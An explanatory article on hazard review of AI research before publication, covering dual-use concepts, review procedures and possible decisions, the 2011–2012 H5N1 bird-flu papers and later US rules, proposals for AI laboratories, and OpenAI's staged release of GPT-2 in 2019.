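# Hazard review of AI research before publication

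## What a hazard review before publication is

In a hazard review, an organization checks whether a piece of research could enable serious harm and decides what to do about it before the research is released. The organization may be the laboratory or university that employs the authors, a government institute, or the conference or journal they submit to. Reviewers can approve a paper unchanged, ask for changes, delay its release, limit who sees it, or block it.

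The practice rests on two older ideas, dual use and information hazards. Research has dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a method for generating speech can give a patient back a lost voice, and can also help a fraudster imitate someone's daughter on the phone. Biologists use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for studies that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm and that therefore get extra oversight. An information hazard, which lab policies often shorten to "infohazard", is a risk that arises because true information spreads. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) uses it very broadly, covering spoiled film plots as well as weapon blueprints. The paper leaves open how common or serious these harms are, so labeling a paper an information hazard does not settle whether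 to publish it.

### Why the question arose in AI

Biologists and computer-security researchers had procedures for dangerous findings well before AI researchers did. AI research moved quickly, and its publication habits left few points at which anyone could check a paper for hazards. A preprint, a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, can appear within days of the last experiment. Researchers often release code with it, so readers can run the result without rebuilding it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that many leading conferences were moving towards requiring authors to share code and data. No funder or regulator had to approve a paper before it was published.

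The basic argument for checking research before publication is that release is hard to reverse. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) described an "access ratchet", in which nobody can generally take back access to a tool once it has become easy to use and has proved valuable to people who misuse it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes requiring high-risk organizations to submit their results to outside verification authorities for approval before publishing, perhaps with automated classifiers to speed up the check. Today, AI organizations mostly run reviews they designed themselves.

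### Five checks that resemble it

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is valid, new and significant. A paper that meets all three criteria can be dangerous precisely because its method works, since criminals can use it too. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, proposed that conferences and journals judge a paper's scientific merit and its risks separately. Ordinary referees would assess how well the authors had discussed the consequences of their work, and a separate panel from several disciplines would decide whether the risk called for withholding anything.

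Human-subjects ethics review protects the people who take part in a study. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) carry it out, usually before the research starts. Under the federal regulation that governs them, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as part of its remit (HHS, *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). A hazard review examines those effects. If an IRB approves a speech study, for example, it has considered whether the recorded speakers gave proper consent, but not how fraudsters might use the results. Much privately funded AI work falls outside the boards' authority.

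Legal and trade-secret clearance protects the organization's property, whereas a hazard review concerns harm to people outside the organization. Bostrom counts the loss of intellectual property to a rival as an information hazard, but that loss harms the firm itself. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding code for safety or for profit, as Partnership on AI conceded, because the published paper is incomplete in the same way in both cases. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures partly so that laboratories could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

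Reputational review, in which managers or press officers ask how a paper will make the organization look, is harder to separate from hazard review. Partnership on AI's project page on publication norms lists having fewer public-relations and legal problems among the reasons for a company to review its research. One rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine the paper published anonymously, which would remove the embarrassment but not the hazard.

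Finally, hazard review is distinct from deciding whether to release a model. It can cover a paper that doesn't come with a model, such as a description of an attack, and companies can release models without publishing any research on them. The two often arise together, as when OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 in 2019 but held back the trained weights, the numbers that make the model run.

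### The parts of a review

Suppose four researchers at a company laboratory have found a way to clone a voice from five seconds of recorded speech. They want to publish a paper on it, with their code and a trained model. An appendix gives the exact settings that got their cloned voices past three banks' telephone identity checks.

First, a hazard review needs a trigger, something that sends the paper to review. The simplest trigger is the authors' own answer on a form. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on language models that assist peer reviewers, includes a completed checklist of this kind. Its authors marked the item on safeguards for models or data with a high risk of misuse as not applicable because their models had "no high-risk dual-use potential". They may well be right, but the judgement is theirs alone, and authors in a hurry have an incentive to give the same answer. A laboratory can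 instead list the kinds of work that must go to review. Partnership on AI suggested several features that might put research in a higher risk class, including techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable and research that enables the impersonation of humans. The voice paper has both features. A list also lets low-risk papers through quickly, which is important because researchers will avoid a review that is too cumbersome.

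Neither kind of trigger handles what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem, where two papers that each look harmless can be combined into something harmful. A reviewer who sees one paper at a time is unlikely to notice the danger.

The next step is to choose reviewers. The four authors know their method better than anyone, but few AI researchers are trained in risk assessment. The Partnership on AI page raises the possibility of a shared pool of advisers, bound by non-disclosure agreements, that would include security experts, social scientists, members of affected communities and science-fiction writers. For the voice paper, a sensible panel might consist of a speech researcher from another team, a member of the laboratory's security staff and a bank fraud investigator. The investigator would be the most likely to point out that scammers can already fake a caller's number,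 so they could easily add a cloned voice to an existing scam.

The criteria are the questions that the panel asks, and most require it to weigh expected harm against expected benefit. One question that often recurs is how much counterfactual uplift a paper provides, meaning the help it gives a misuser beyond what is already available or soon will be. If free software already clones a voice from ten seconds of speech, the new method adds fairly little for a fraudster, but the bank settings add a great deal.

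It also helps to ask which part of the package carries the danger. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three hazards, loosely following Bostrom:

- A product hazard is software that people can use for harm directly, with little skill. Here it is the trained model.
- A data hazard is detailed information that helps someone with some technical ability, such as the settings in the appendix.
- An attention hazard lies in pointing people towards an idea. A press release announcing that cloned voices fool banks would do that even if it contained no technical detail.

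The remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet reduces the attention hazard, but banks and telephone companies may not spend money on defences until there is some public concern. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea also often backfire, Bostrom warned, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

### The possible decisions

Reviewers have more choices than yes and no. The table puts them in rough order of restriction.

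| Decision | What the organization does | The voice-cloning paper |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Releases everything | Paper, appendix, code and model go online together |
| Publish with mitigations | Releases the work with safeguards attached | The model watermarks its output, and the licence forbids cloning a voice without consent |
| Redact | Removes particular details from a paper that it otherwise publishes | The bank settings come out of the appendix |
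| Delay | Holds the work back for a time | The banks get ninety days to change their checks |
| Stage | Publishes in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse | The paper comes first, then a weaker model, then the full one |
| Restrict access | Gives some or all of the material only to vetted people | Researchers who build detectors of fake speech can apply for the model |
| Withhold | Publishes nothing | The work stays inside the company |

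The order is only rough because the decisions affect different aspects of a release. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort release options by content, timing and distribution. Redaction changes the content, delay changes the timing, and restricted access changes the distribution. A panel can combine them. Permanently redacting the one useful passage may be a greater loss to readers than delaying the whole paper by three months.

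A laboratory that delays publication can announce a fixed date, wait for an outside event such as another group publishing the same result, or set a date to reconsider the question. Under tiered access, an organization sorts the material by hazard and gives the riskier tiers only to vetted applicants. Other researchers cannot reproduce the work while the material is withheld from them, and Partnership on AI acknowledges that vetting applicants and enforcing conditions of use are difficult.

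A delay also needs a purpose. The usual model is responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell those who can fix a weakness about it and give them time to do so before publishing. The practice comes from computer security, where a software flaw normally has an obvious owner, but AI findings often lack one. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human vision, so there is no vendor to warn. The voice paper is a mixed case. Its authors can write to three banks about the identity checks, but they have no way to warn every grandparent who might get a call.

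Suppose the panel wants to redact the bank settings, hold the paper for ninety days while the banks respond, and give the model only to vetted applicants.

### Escalation, appeal and the record

The panel may lack the power to do all of that. It can perhaps order a redaction, but the research director must decide whether to contact three banks in the company's name. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority because the first reviewer is unable or not allowed to settle it. An appeal is started by the authors, who might show that a rival group posted the same bank settings last week, so further delay would protect nobody.

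It matters a good deal who makes the final decision. Under the Common Rule, which covers human-subjects research, officials of an institution may stop a study that its IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that the IRB has not approved. AI laboratories can choose who has the final say. A panel whose refusal binds the director has a different role from one that only advises, even if both ask the same questions on the same form. Partnership on AI expected authors to resent the process and regard a decision as arbitrary or ideological if they could not see how it was reached.

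The last part of a hazard review is the record. The Common Rule is again a thorough model. It requires an IRB's minutes to give attendance, the votes for, against and abstaining, the reasons for requiring changes or disapproving a study, and a summary of disputed issues, and the institution must keep them for at least three years. These duties do not extend to a company's hazard review. For the voice paper, a useful record would state who sat on the panel, why the settings were removed, what the banks replied and when someone should revisit the decision. Without it, nobody could later check whether the panel had judged well. The record also summarizes how to misuse the research, so the laboratory has to guard it and may be able to publish only part of it.

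### What a late review can achieve

In March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 decision, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which members of the AI community acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, which consisted of a paper, code, training data and a trained model. The cases included video synthesis and the automatic detection of software vulnerabilities. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported the results of the exercise, and of a second run with a Partnership working group, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*

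Their main point was that review is more realistically a way to delay publication than to prevent it altogether. Other laboratories may be close to the same result and may choose to publish it, so one organization's refusal may keep similar research from becoming available for only a few months or years. The value of the review then depends on what people do with that time and on whether the research stays secret. Several participants feared that leaks would force an organization to publish before it was ready.

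This reasoning comes from a role-play, not from measured delays, and it applies best to fields where several groups are racing towards the same thing. An odd finding that nobody else is pursuing might stay unpublished much longer. The organizers also surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. Some held that openness remains the best norm in almost all cases, some thought that review before publication could be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, it should use common standards instead of having each organization invent its own.

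Many participants added that a project is easier to change at the design stage than when it is finished. Partnership on AI made this the first of its two recommendations to research leaders in 2021, advising them to review possible consequences at several points, beginning when a team first forms the idea. The review could be a formal approval process or a regular conversation, with more scrutiny for high-stakes applications and large advances. The practical suggestions included seminars in which some colleagues think up misuses and others think up defences, a social scientist on the team, and a public account of how the review works. If someone had asked the voice-cloning team about consequences in the first month, the team might have worked with the banks to test their checks and not needed the disputed appendix.

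The Partnership said that some companies at the time had internal reviews but rarely published the details, and that universities generally had no such reviews apart from IRBs. It admitted that informal discussion lacks the rigour of an IRB and would miss some risks at first.

The second recommendation was to commend researchers who point out the dangers of their own work, since they have incentives to stay silent. A researcher who raises a concern may lose funding, have a paper rejected, or see a competitor publish first during a long review. Partnership on AI has considered a partial remedy for the last of these problems. Researchers would publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string of characters computed from the text, which could later prove that they had the result without revealing it now. They could then claim priority, but the hash would not earn them citations while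 the paper was held back.

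## The life-sciences model: the H5N1 papers and dual-use research rules

Several proposals for reviewing AI research before publication borrow from biology, where the hardest case involved the H5N1 strain of bird flu. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 59 percent of those known to have caught it. The danger was limited mainly because the virus did not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two teams altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

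### Two papers, reviewed twice

The US government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises federal agencies. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the members studied them for five and a half weeks, exchanging hundreds of emails and spending more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never asked for a restriction before, and in 2005 it had approved open publication of two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus.

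The members were unanimous in their advice. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they explained that the possible harm was of "unusually high magnitude" and outweighed the benefits of publishing in full. Their advice was not binding, but the Department of Health and Human Services agreed with it and asked the authors and editors to follow it. The editors would consider redacted papers only if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories could still get the missing details, so the government began looking for a secure way to share them.

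In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured full publication, and both teams revised their manuscripts.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time all 18 voting members wanted Kawaoka's paper published in full, and they voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. They also expected the mutation data to help surveillance, and feared that other countries would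 resent the United States for withholding it. The minority considered Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that surveillance teams could make much use of them soon.

The same experts read the same manuscript and reached opposite conclusions about a factual question. The NSABB later conceded in *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

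The choice in front of the members had also changed. In November they could ask for redaction because they assumed that someone would build a channel for the withheld details. By March no such channel existed. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that officials had in effect taken redaction off the table and left a choice between everything and nothing. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reports his further charge that the meeting was full of flu researchers with an interest in the result, while disinterested experts he had suggested received no invitation. Osterholm was on the losing side, so his account needs some caution. But the board's own findings call for a controlled-access mechanism as a "critical need", which supports him on the main point. Nobody can tell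 from the vote what the members would have chosen if redaction had still been practical. (Microsoft's Paraphrase Project later released a biosecurity paper's sensitive material through tiered access of roughly this kind.)

In April the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, announced that the government concurred (Collins 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June (Science News 2012, *Designer Flu*). Fouchier had also been legally required to get an export licence from the Dutch government before he could submit the revised version (Scientific American, *Mutant-Flu Paper Published*).

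The review delayed one paper by a little over five months and the other by seven, counting from the first recommendation. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 literature review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues for AI laboratories, counts this as a partial success because the review and the moratorium gave governments time to write new safety rules. The Partnership on AI role-play similarly concluded that review mainly provides time. It is less clear that the delay helped much in defending against a misused flu virus, since a vaccine programme takes longer than seven months to organize.

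### How an institution reviews dual-use research

The board concluded that review should begin long before there is a manuscript. Nobody on either side disputed this, and participants in the Partnership on AI role-play reached the same conclusion. The day before the March vote was announced, the US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern. Under the policy, federal agencies had to review the research they were funding on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. A companion policy of 2014 also placed duties on universities and other institutions.

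Under those rules a review went roughly as follows:

1. The principal investigator, the scientist who runs the project, checked whether it used any of the 15 listed agents. If it did not, the policy did not apply.
2. If it did, the investigator asked whether the work could produce any of seven listed effects, such as making an agent spread more easily, widening the range of hosts it infects, or defeating a vaccine.
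3. An institutional review entity, a committee with members who understood both the science and its risks, checked the investigator's answers. It then decided whether the project met the definition of DURC.
4. If the project met the definition, the committee weighed risks against benefits and worked with the investigator on a mitigation plan. The plan could change the experiment, add security or biosafety measures, and settle in advance how the team would communicate its results.
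5. The funding agency reviewed the plan and could make it a condition of the grant.

Projects could drop out at any of the first three steps, and labeling a remaining project DURC did not mean rejecting it. The board always maintained that scientists should carry out most such research and could publish it responsibly. For the small remainder, its November 2012 draft proposed four warning signs: the work creates a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or weak, and a misuser would need little further information and only accessible skills and equipment. A paper need not show all four, and the board thought the others might hardly matter if the first was alarming enough.

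This procedure is weakest at the start because it depends on the investigator recognizing and reporting the hazard. The committee also sees only research that falls within the lists. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the Meselson Center at the research organization RAND, cites the board's later admission that the US policies had captured only a small fraction of the relevant work. The policies also applied only to federally funded research.

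### From lists to a funding ban

In 2024 the government merged the DURC rules with rules for pathogens that researchers had made more capable of causing a pandemic. In May 2025, in Executive Order 14292, President Trump told NIH and other funders to suspend or review "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties, and ordered a new policy to replace the merged one. The White House science office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. NIH announced the policy eight days later.

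The new policy covers much more research than the old one and restricts it much more severely. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), a legal summary, describes the change as a shift from relying on lists to assessing risk. Institutions must now assess all their proposed and ongoing life-sciences projects, whatever organism they use, against seven dangerous outcomes. A project cannot receive federal money if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of these outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Borderline projects may still get funding, but only after a risk-benefit analysis, a mitigation plan and a review by an independent body that serves the whole government. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years.

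Under these rules, the two bird-flu studies probably could not be done with American public money. Wain-Hobson (2026), who supports the ban, names them in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* as examples of what it prohibits. The rules move the decisive check from the paper to the grant application, where the 2012 board had wanted it, though the board had asked for case-by-case analysis, not a prohibition.

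Other scientists object to the wording. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, warns that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes that it is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. The article also mentions 40 projects that funders suspended in 2025 and have not reinstated. About half of them concern tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. The funding agencies have 120 days, until November 2026, to issue guidance, which may clear up some of the uncertainty.

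The policy addresses AI only marginally. It allows purely computational biology unless the work involves a country or institution that the government considers a concern, but the ban applies once the computation leads to a biological agent with the prohibited properties. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI. A paper describing an AI tool for designing proteins could therefore go unrestricted, even if its readers learned something dangerous from it.

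### What carries over to machine learning

An AI laboratory could copy the five steps of a DURC review with few changes. It could ask the team a screening question, send the answers to a committee, and agree on a publication plan before the work begins. But the steps depend on features of biology that machine learning often lacks.

Biologists could begin with a list because pathogens have names, and a committee can quickly establish whether a project involves anthrax. Machine-learning methods are harder to classify by hazard, since the same training technique may improve both a translation system and a tool for writing malicious software. The nearest AI equivalent is a list of worrying capabilities or features, like the one Partnership on AI drew up in 2021, but people can disagree about whether a paper belongs on it. American biology rules have now replaced the list of agents with a list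 of outcomes. An outcome-based rule is easier to adapt to AI, but it would draw the same complaints about vague wording.

Physical containment is harder to replace. Somebody who reads a flu paper still has no virus. They need biological material, a suitable laboratory and trained hands, and in the United States government inspectors visit laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents. An AI team that publishes its code and trained weights hands over the working thing itself. The substitute is to keep the weights on the laboratory's own servers and let outsiders use the model under supervision, but that does nothing for an idea which fits in a paragraph. Wasil and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company where each employee has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping a secret. If 500 people know it, the chance that somebody leaks it is 92 percent. (For 100 people they give 60 percent,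 but that is roughly the chance that everybody keeps quiet. The chance of a leak is about 39 percent.)

For the same reason, replication is usually faster in AI. The board's fourth warning sign, that a misuser needs little more than the paper and ordinary skills, was meant to pick out rare and alarming cases in biology, but a machine-learning paper with good code meets it by design. A reviewer who applied the sign unchanged would flag a large share of the field's papers. However, a paper on training a very large model may be useless for some time to anyone without a data centre, so withholding the weights while publishing the method can still slow people down. Defenders sometimes gain from the speed too. A company can repair a software flaw within days, so a short delay may achieve more in AI than it could in flu research.

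NIH could press the bird-flu researchers because it had paid for their work, and an institution that ignores the 2026 policy risks its federal grants. But the companies that produce much of the leading AI research pay for it themselves. An employer can take the funder's place, and has even more power over its staff, but it also profits from some publications and loses from others. A public funder has less reason to rush out a risky paper because a competitor is about to announce something similar. Biology's new rules don't cover privately funded research either, and extending them would require Congress to pass a law. Governments have passed such laws only in exceptional fields, as the United States did in 1946 when it made information on nuclear production secret by default.

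The flu research community was small in 2012. A few dozen people could halt a line of experiments because they led most of the laboratories capable of doing it. No group that size could do the same for machine learning as a whole, although the leaders of a handful of companies might be able to halt work that needs the largest computers. A small community also makes it harder to find disinterested reviewers. Osterholm complained that most of the people who knew enough to judge the papers wanted to do similar experiments. An AI laboratory that chooses reviewers from among the authors' colleagues will have the same problem.

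The biological model still seems useful for AI. The parts worth borrowing appear to be the early start, the second reviewer and the written plan for communicating results. A list of forbidden topics would be the easiest part to copy but probably the least useful.

### Three adaptations

The earliest concrete proposal, and the least specific, is the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which grew out of two workshops held with Partnership on AI. It suggested creating a category for AI research similar to DURC. Work in the category might need special authorization before it began, or a more extensive review before publication. Referees could score papers by risk so that harmless ones would not wait in the same queue as risky ones. The institute left the definition of the category to future guidelines. Writing that definition would be difficult because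 the proposal offers no equivalent to the list of 15 agents that biologists started from.

The institute was more thorough about what might go wrong. Stricter norms could hurt newcomers from countries with little AI research, who might not know the rules. Companies with a stake in a model could use safety as a pretext for suppressing bad news about it. Rejected work might move to a "black market" where no critic would see it. The institute thought this last outcome unlikely, because researchers need respectable publications for their careers. This reasoning underrates preprints, which still earn their authors some credit.

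The institute wanted publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers, with the reasons for each rejection, to guard against biased decisions. That would be a good safeguard for ordinary misconduct, but for hazardous research the list could easily help people find work they want to misuse. The reasons would have to stay vague or go only to an auditor.

Wasil and colleagues offer a far more specific plan, aimed at the companies building the most advanced systems. They model their catastrophic risk review board partly on the NSABB. The board would include at least one person from each of the laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read a paper's abstract and skim the relevant parts, approve anything plainly harmless, and study the rest before recommending full, partial or no publication. They might have two weeks to respond. Judging by how much the leading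 laboratories published in 2022, Wasil and colleagues expect only three to ten major decisions to need a full review, so the workload looks manageable. Researchers could also consult the board while planning a project.

Before a major decision, the team would complete a questionnaire. In one exercise, the team supposes that the release has led to a catastrophe, defined as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and works out what might have happened. If it can think of a halfway plausible explanation, it should look for another way to release the work. Other questions, which have no real parallel in the bird-flu case, cover whether a paper would speed up competition between AI developers, whether it would help the least cautious ones most, and how the laboratory itself would react if a rival published the same thing. Finally, the team writes down what it wants to release, to whom, when, how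 and why.

For papers that the laboratory holds back, the plan expands on the hash that Partnership on AI considered. The authors would deposit a time-stamped copy in an encrypted repository, with a note on why they did not publish. They would release it if another team published a similar enough finding, and could choose to release it after a fixed period. Someone would have to decide which findings are similar enough.

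Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a questionnaire can become a formality that people fill in after they have made up their minds, and that a board member who knows the chief executive is excited about a paper may fear retaliation for opposing it. The proposal lets each laboratory decide whether the board's advice is binding, which seems to me its largest gap. The NSABB also only advised, but unlike an internal board that only advises, in private, it was independent of the researchers' employers and its disagreements became public.

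RAND's 2025 framework adapts rules for biological research to cover some AI work. A RAND centre wrote it for its own use, because its work on subjects such as AI in biology falls outside the federal lists. The framework keeps the definition of DURC almost word for word but applies it only to information, not to materials or equipment. The investigator fills in one form before submitting a research proposal and a second within eight weeks of starting, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner. At the end, the team completes both forms again, and reviewers compare the new answers with the old ones. The answers are used to rate the project on a grid that combines the probability of harm with its impact. The result can range from no restriction, through limits on publishing methods or data, to stopping the project.

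Repeating the forms can catch hazards that a single review at the start or end of a project would miss, since a team may not know at the start what it will find. The framework still relies heavily on investigators to report their own hazards. An investigator who answers "no" to the first question, whether the project is likely to generate an information hazard, can skip the remaining questions on the first form.

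## OpenAI: from the staged release of GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI was a small laboratory in San Francisco when it chose to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. No outside body required this, whereas the flu researchers had to satisfy a government board and two journals. OpenAI announced the restriction along with the result and published updates over the next nine months, which makes the case fairly easy to reconstruct.

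### What came out in February 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, described GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text coherently for a page or more. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

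OpenAI released a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Readers could learn how GPT-2 worked and how well it performed, but anyone who wanted to run the full model had to train their own.

OpenAI named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them much cheaper.

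OpenAI called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. The label doesn't fit very well, since the public's willingness to believe a fake article can't be patched like a software flaw. OpenAI said it wanted to limit how many organizations could publish a similar model at first, and to give AI researchers time to discuss the implications. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work and that it was not sure the decision was right. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

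### Nine months in four steps

The February post contained no timetable for releasing the full model. In May, OpenAI announced that it would release the model in stages, publishing larger and larger versions with time between them to study the effects. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this plan as a change of position.

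| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Released samples of text from all four sizes, and gave partners the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | Published a technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model's weights and a tool for detecting its text |

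(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table uses the counts from its later posts.)

OpenAI was most specific about its criteria in May. It considered how easily various users could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human work was needed, and when other groups would probably replicate and publish the model. It also looked for signs of misuse, asked experts what misuse it might be missing, and weighed the demand for beneficial uses. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model. It also concluded that many groups could already train something similar, which is an argument from counterfactual uplift. OpenAI did not explain in these posts how it weighed the factors against each other, who made the final decision, or whether anyone could overrule it.

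Four outside partners studied the 774-million-parameter version and the full model. Cornell University tested whether people believed the text. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after the model was fine-tuned (trained further on a particular kind of text).

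Some early results weighed against release. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

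By November, OpenAI had more reassuring evidence from a Cornell survey, in which readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. The small increase over the 774-million version made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

One weakness in this reasoning is that the increment was small partly because OpenAI had already released a model nearly as convincing. Compared with the February version, the full model would probably have looked like a much bigger step. A developer who always compares a new release with the last one can make a large change in small steps without ever deciding whether the total change is acceptable.

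### Other people build the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The software company Hugging Face decided in the spring not to release a large model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of their own text generator, Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a version of its model about the size of those already public. OpenAI took all this as a sign that coordination was "difficult, but possible".

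Connor Leahy, who later co-founded the AI company Conjecture, trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 for about a week on Google's chips. After discussing it with many people, he decided not to release it. His follow-up post, *Addendum*, reported that the model was much weaker than OpenAI's. On one standard test of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model 109. He doubted that it wrote better than OpenAI's smallest version. However, he thought the faults were easy to fix, and that someone could save a good deal of computing by starting from his model.

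Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, got much closer. Neither had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues describe how they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. They estimated that the computing, which Google provided, would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model's scores were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They published the full-size model's weights in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

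Leahy's result suggests that the paper and a large computer were not quite enough to reproduce GPT-2, and that small choices in training made a big difference. The Brown students avoided many of those choices by reusing Grover's settings. OpenAI had withheld its training code, but another group's code worked nearly as well. This is a version of the composition problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described.

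### What the monitoring found

In November, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible when they fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This demonstration by experts is not evidence that any extremist group had tried it.

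Misuse would also have been hard to detect. A fake review or phishing email does not name the model that wrote it, and OpenAI's best detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of the million posts on a social network. The detector would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the human posts, it would flag another 49,500, so about five out of six flagged posts would come from people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

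### What the delay bought, and what it cost

The 2021 report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes the staging as a way to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI and its partners used the time to produce the credibility surveys, the propaganda experiment, a first look at the model's biases and several rounds of work on detection. Some of this might have happened anyway, since researchers outside the partnerships also worked on detection. But the partners could study the full model before the public had it, which is the main advantage of staging over an ordinary release.

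OpenAI had the full model largely to itself for only about six of the nine months, until the Brown version became available. Other developers had released larger language models by November, but OpenAI finished its planned schedule, explaining that it wanted to give the field a complete test case. With these other models available, the last weeks of delay probably did very little to prevent misuse.

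Researchers without a partnership had to wait or pay for their own model. The Brown team could not tell whether its data matched OpenAI's, and OpenAI did not answer its repeated questions, though it did help Leahy evaluate his model. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best available tools for identifying the text they generate.

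OpenAI's own results partly support Cohen. Its detectors became more accurate and robust when it trained them on text from larger models. But this training required only the text, and in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each size and setting, which outsiders could use to train their own detectors. Testing whether a detector would still work after the model was fine-tuned required the weights, and until August only the partners had weights for the two larger versions. Withholding the weights therefore hindered defensive research, but less than Cohen's remark suggests.

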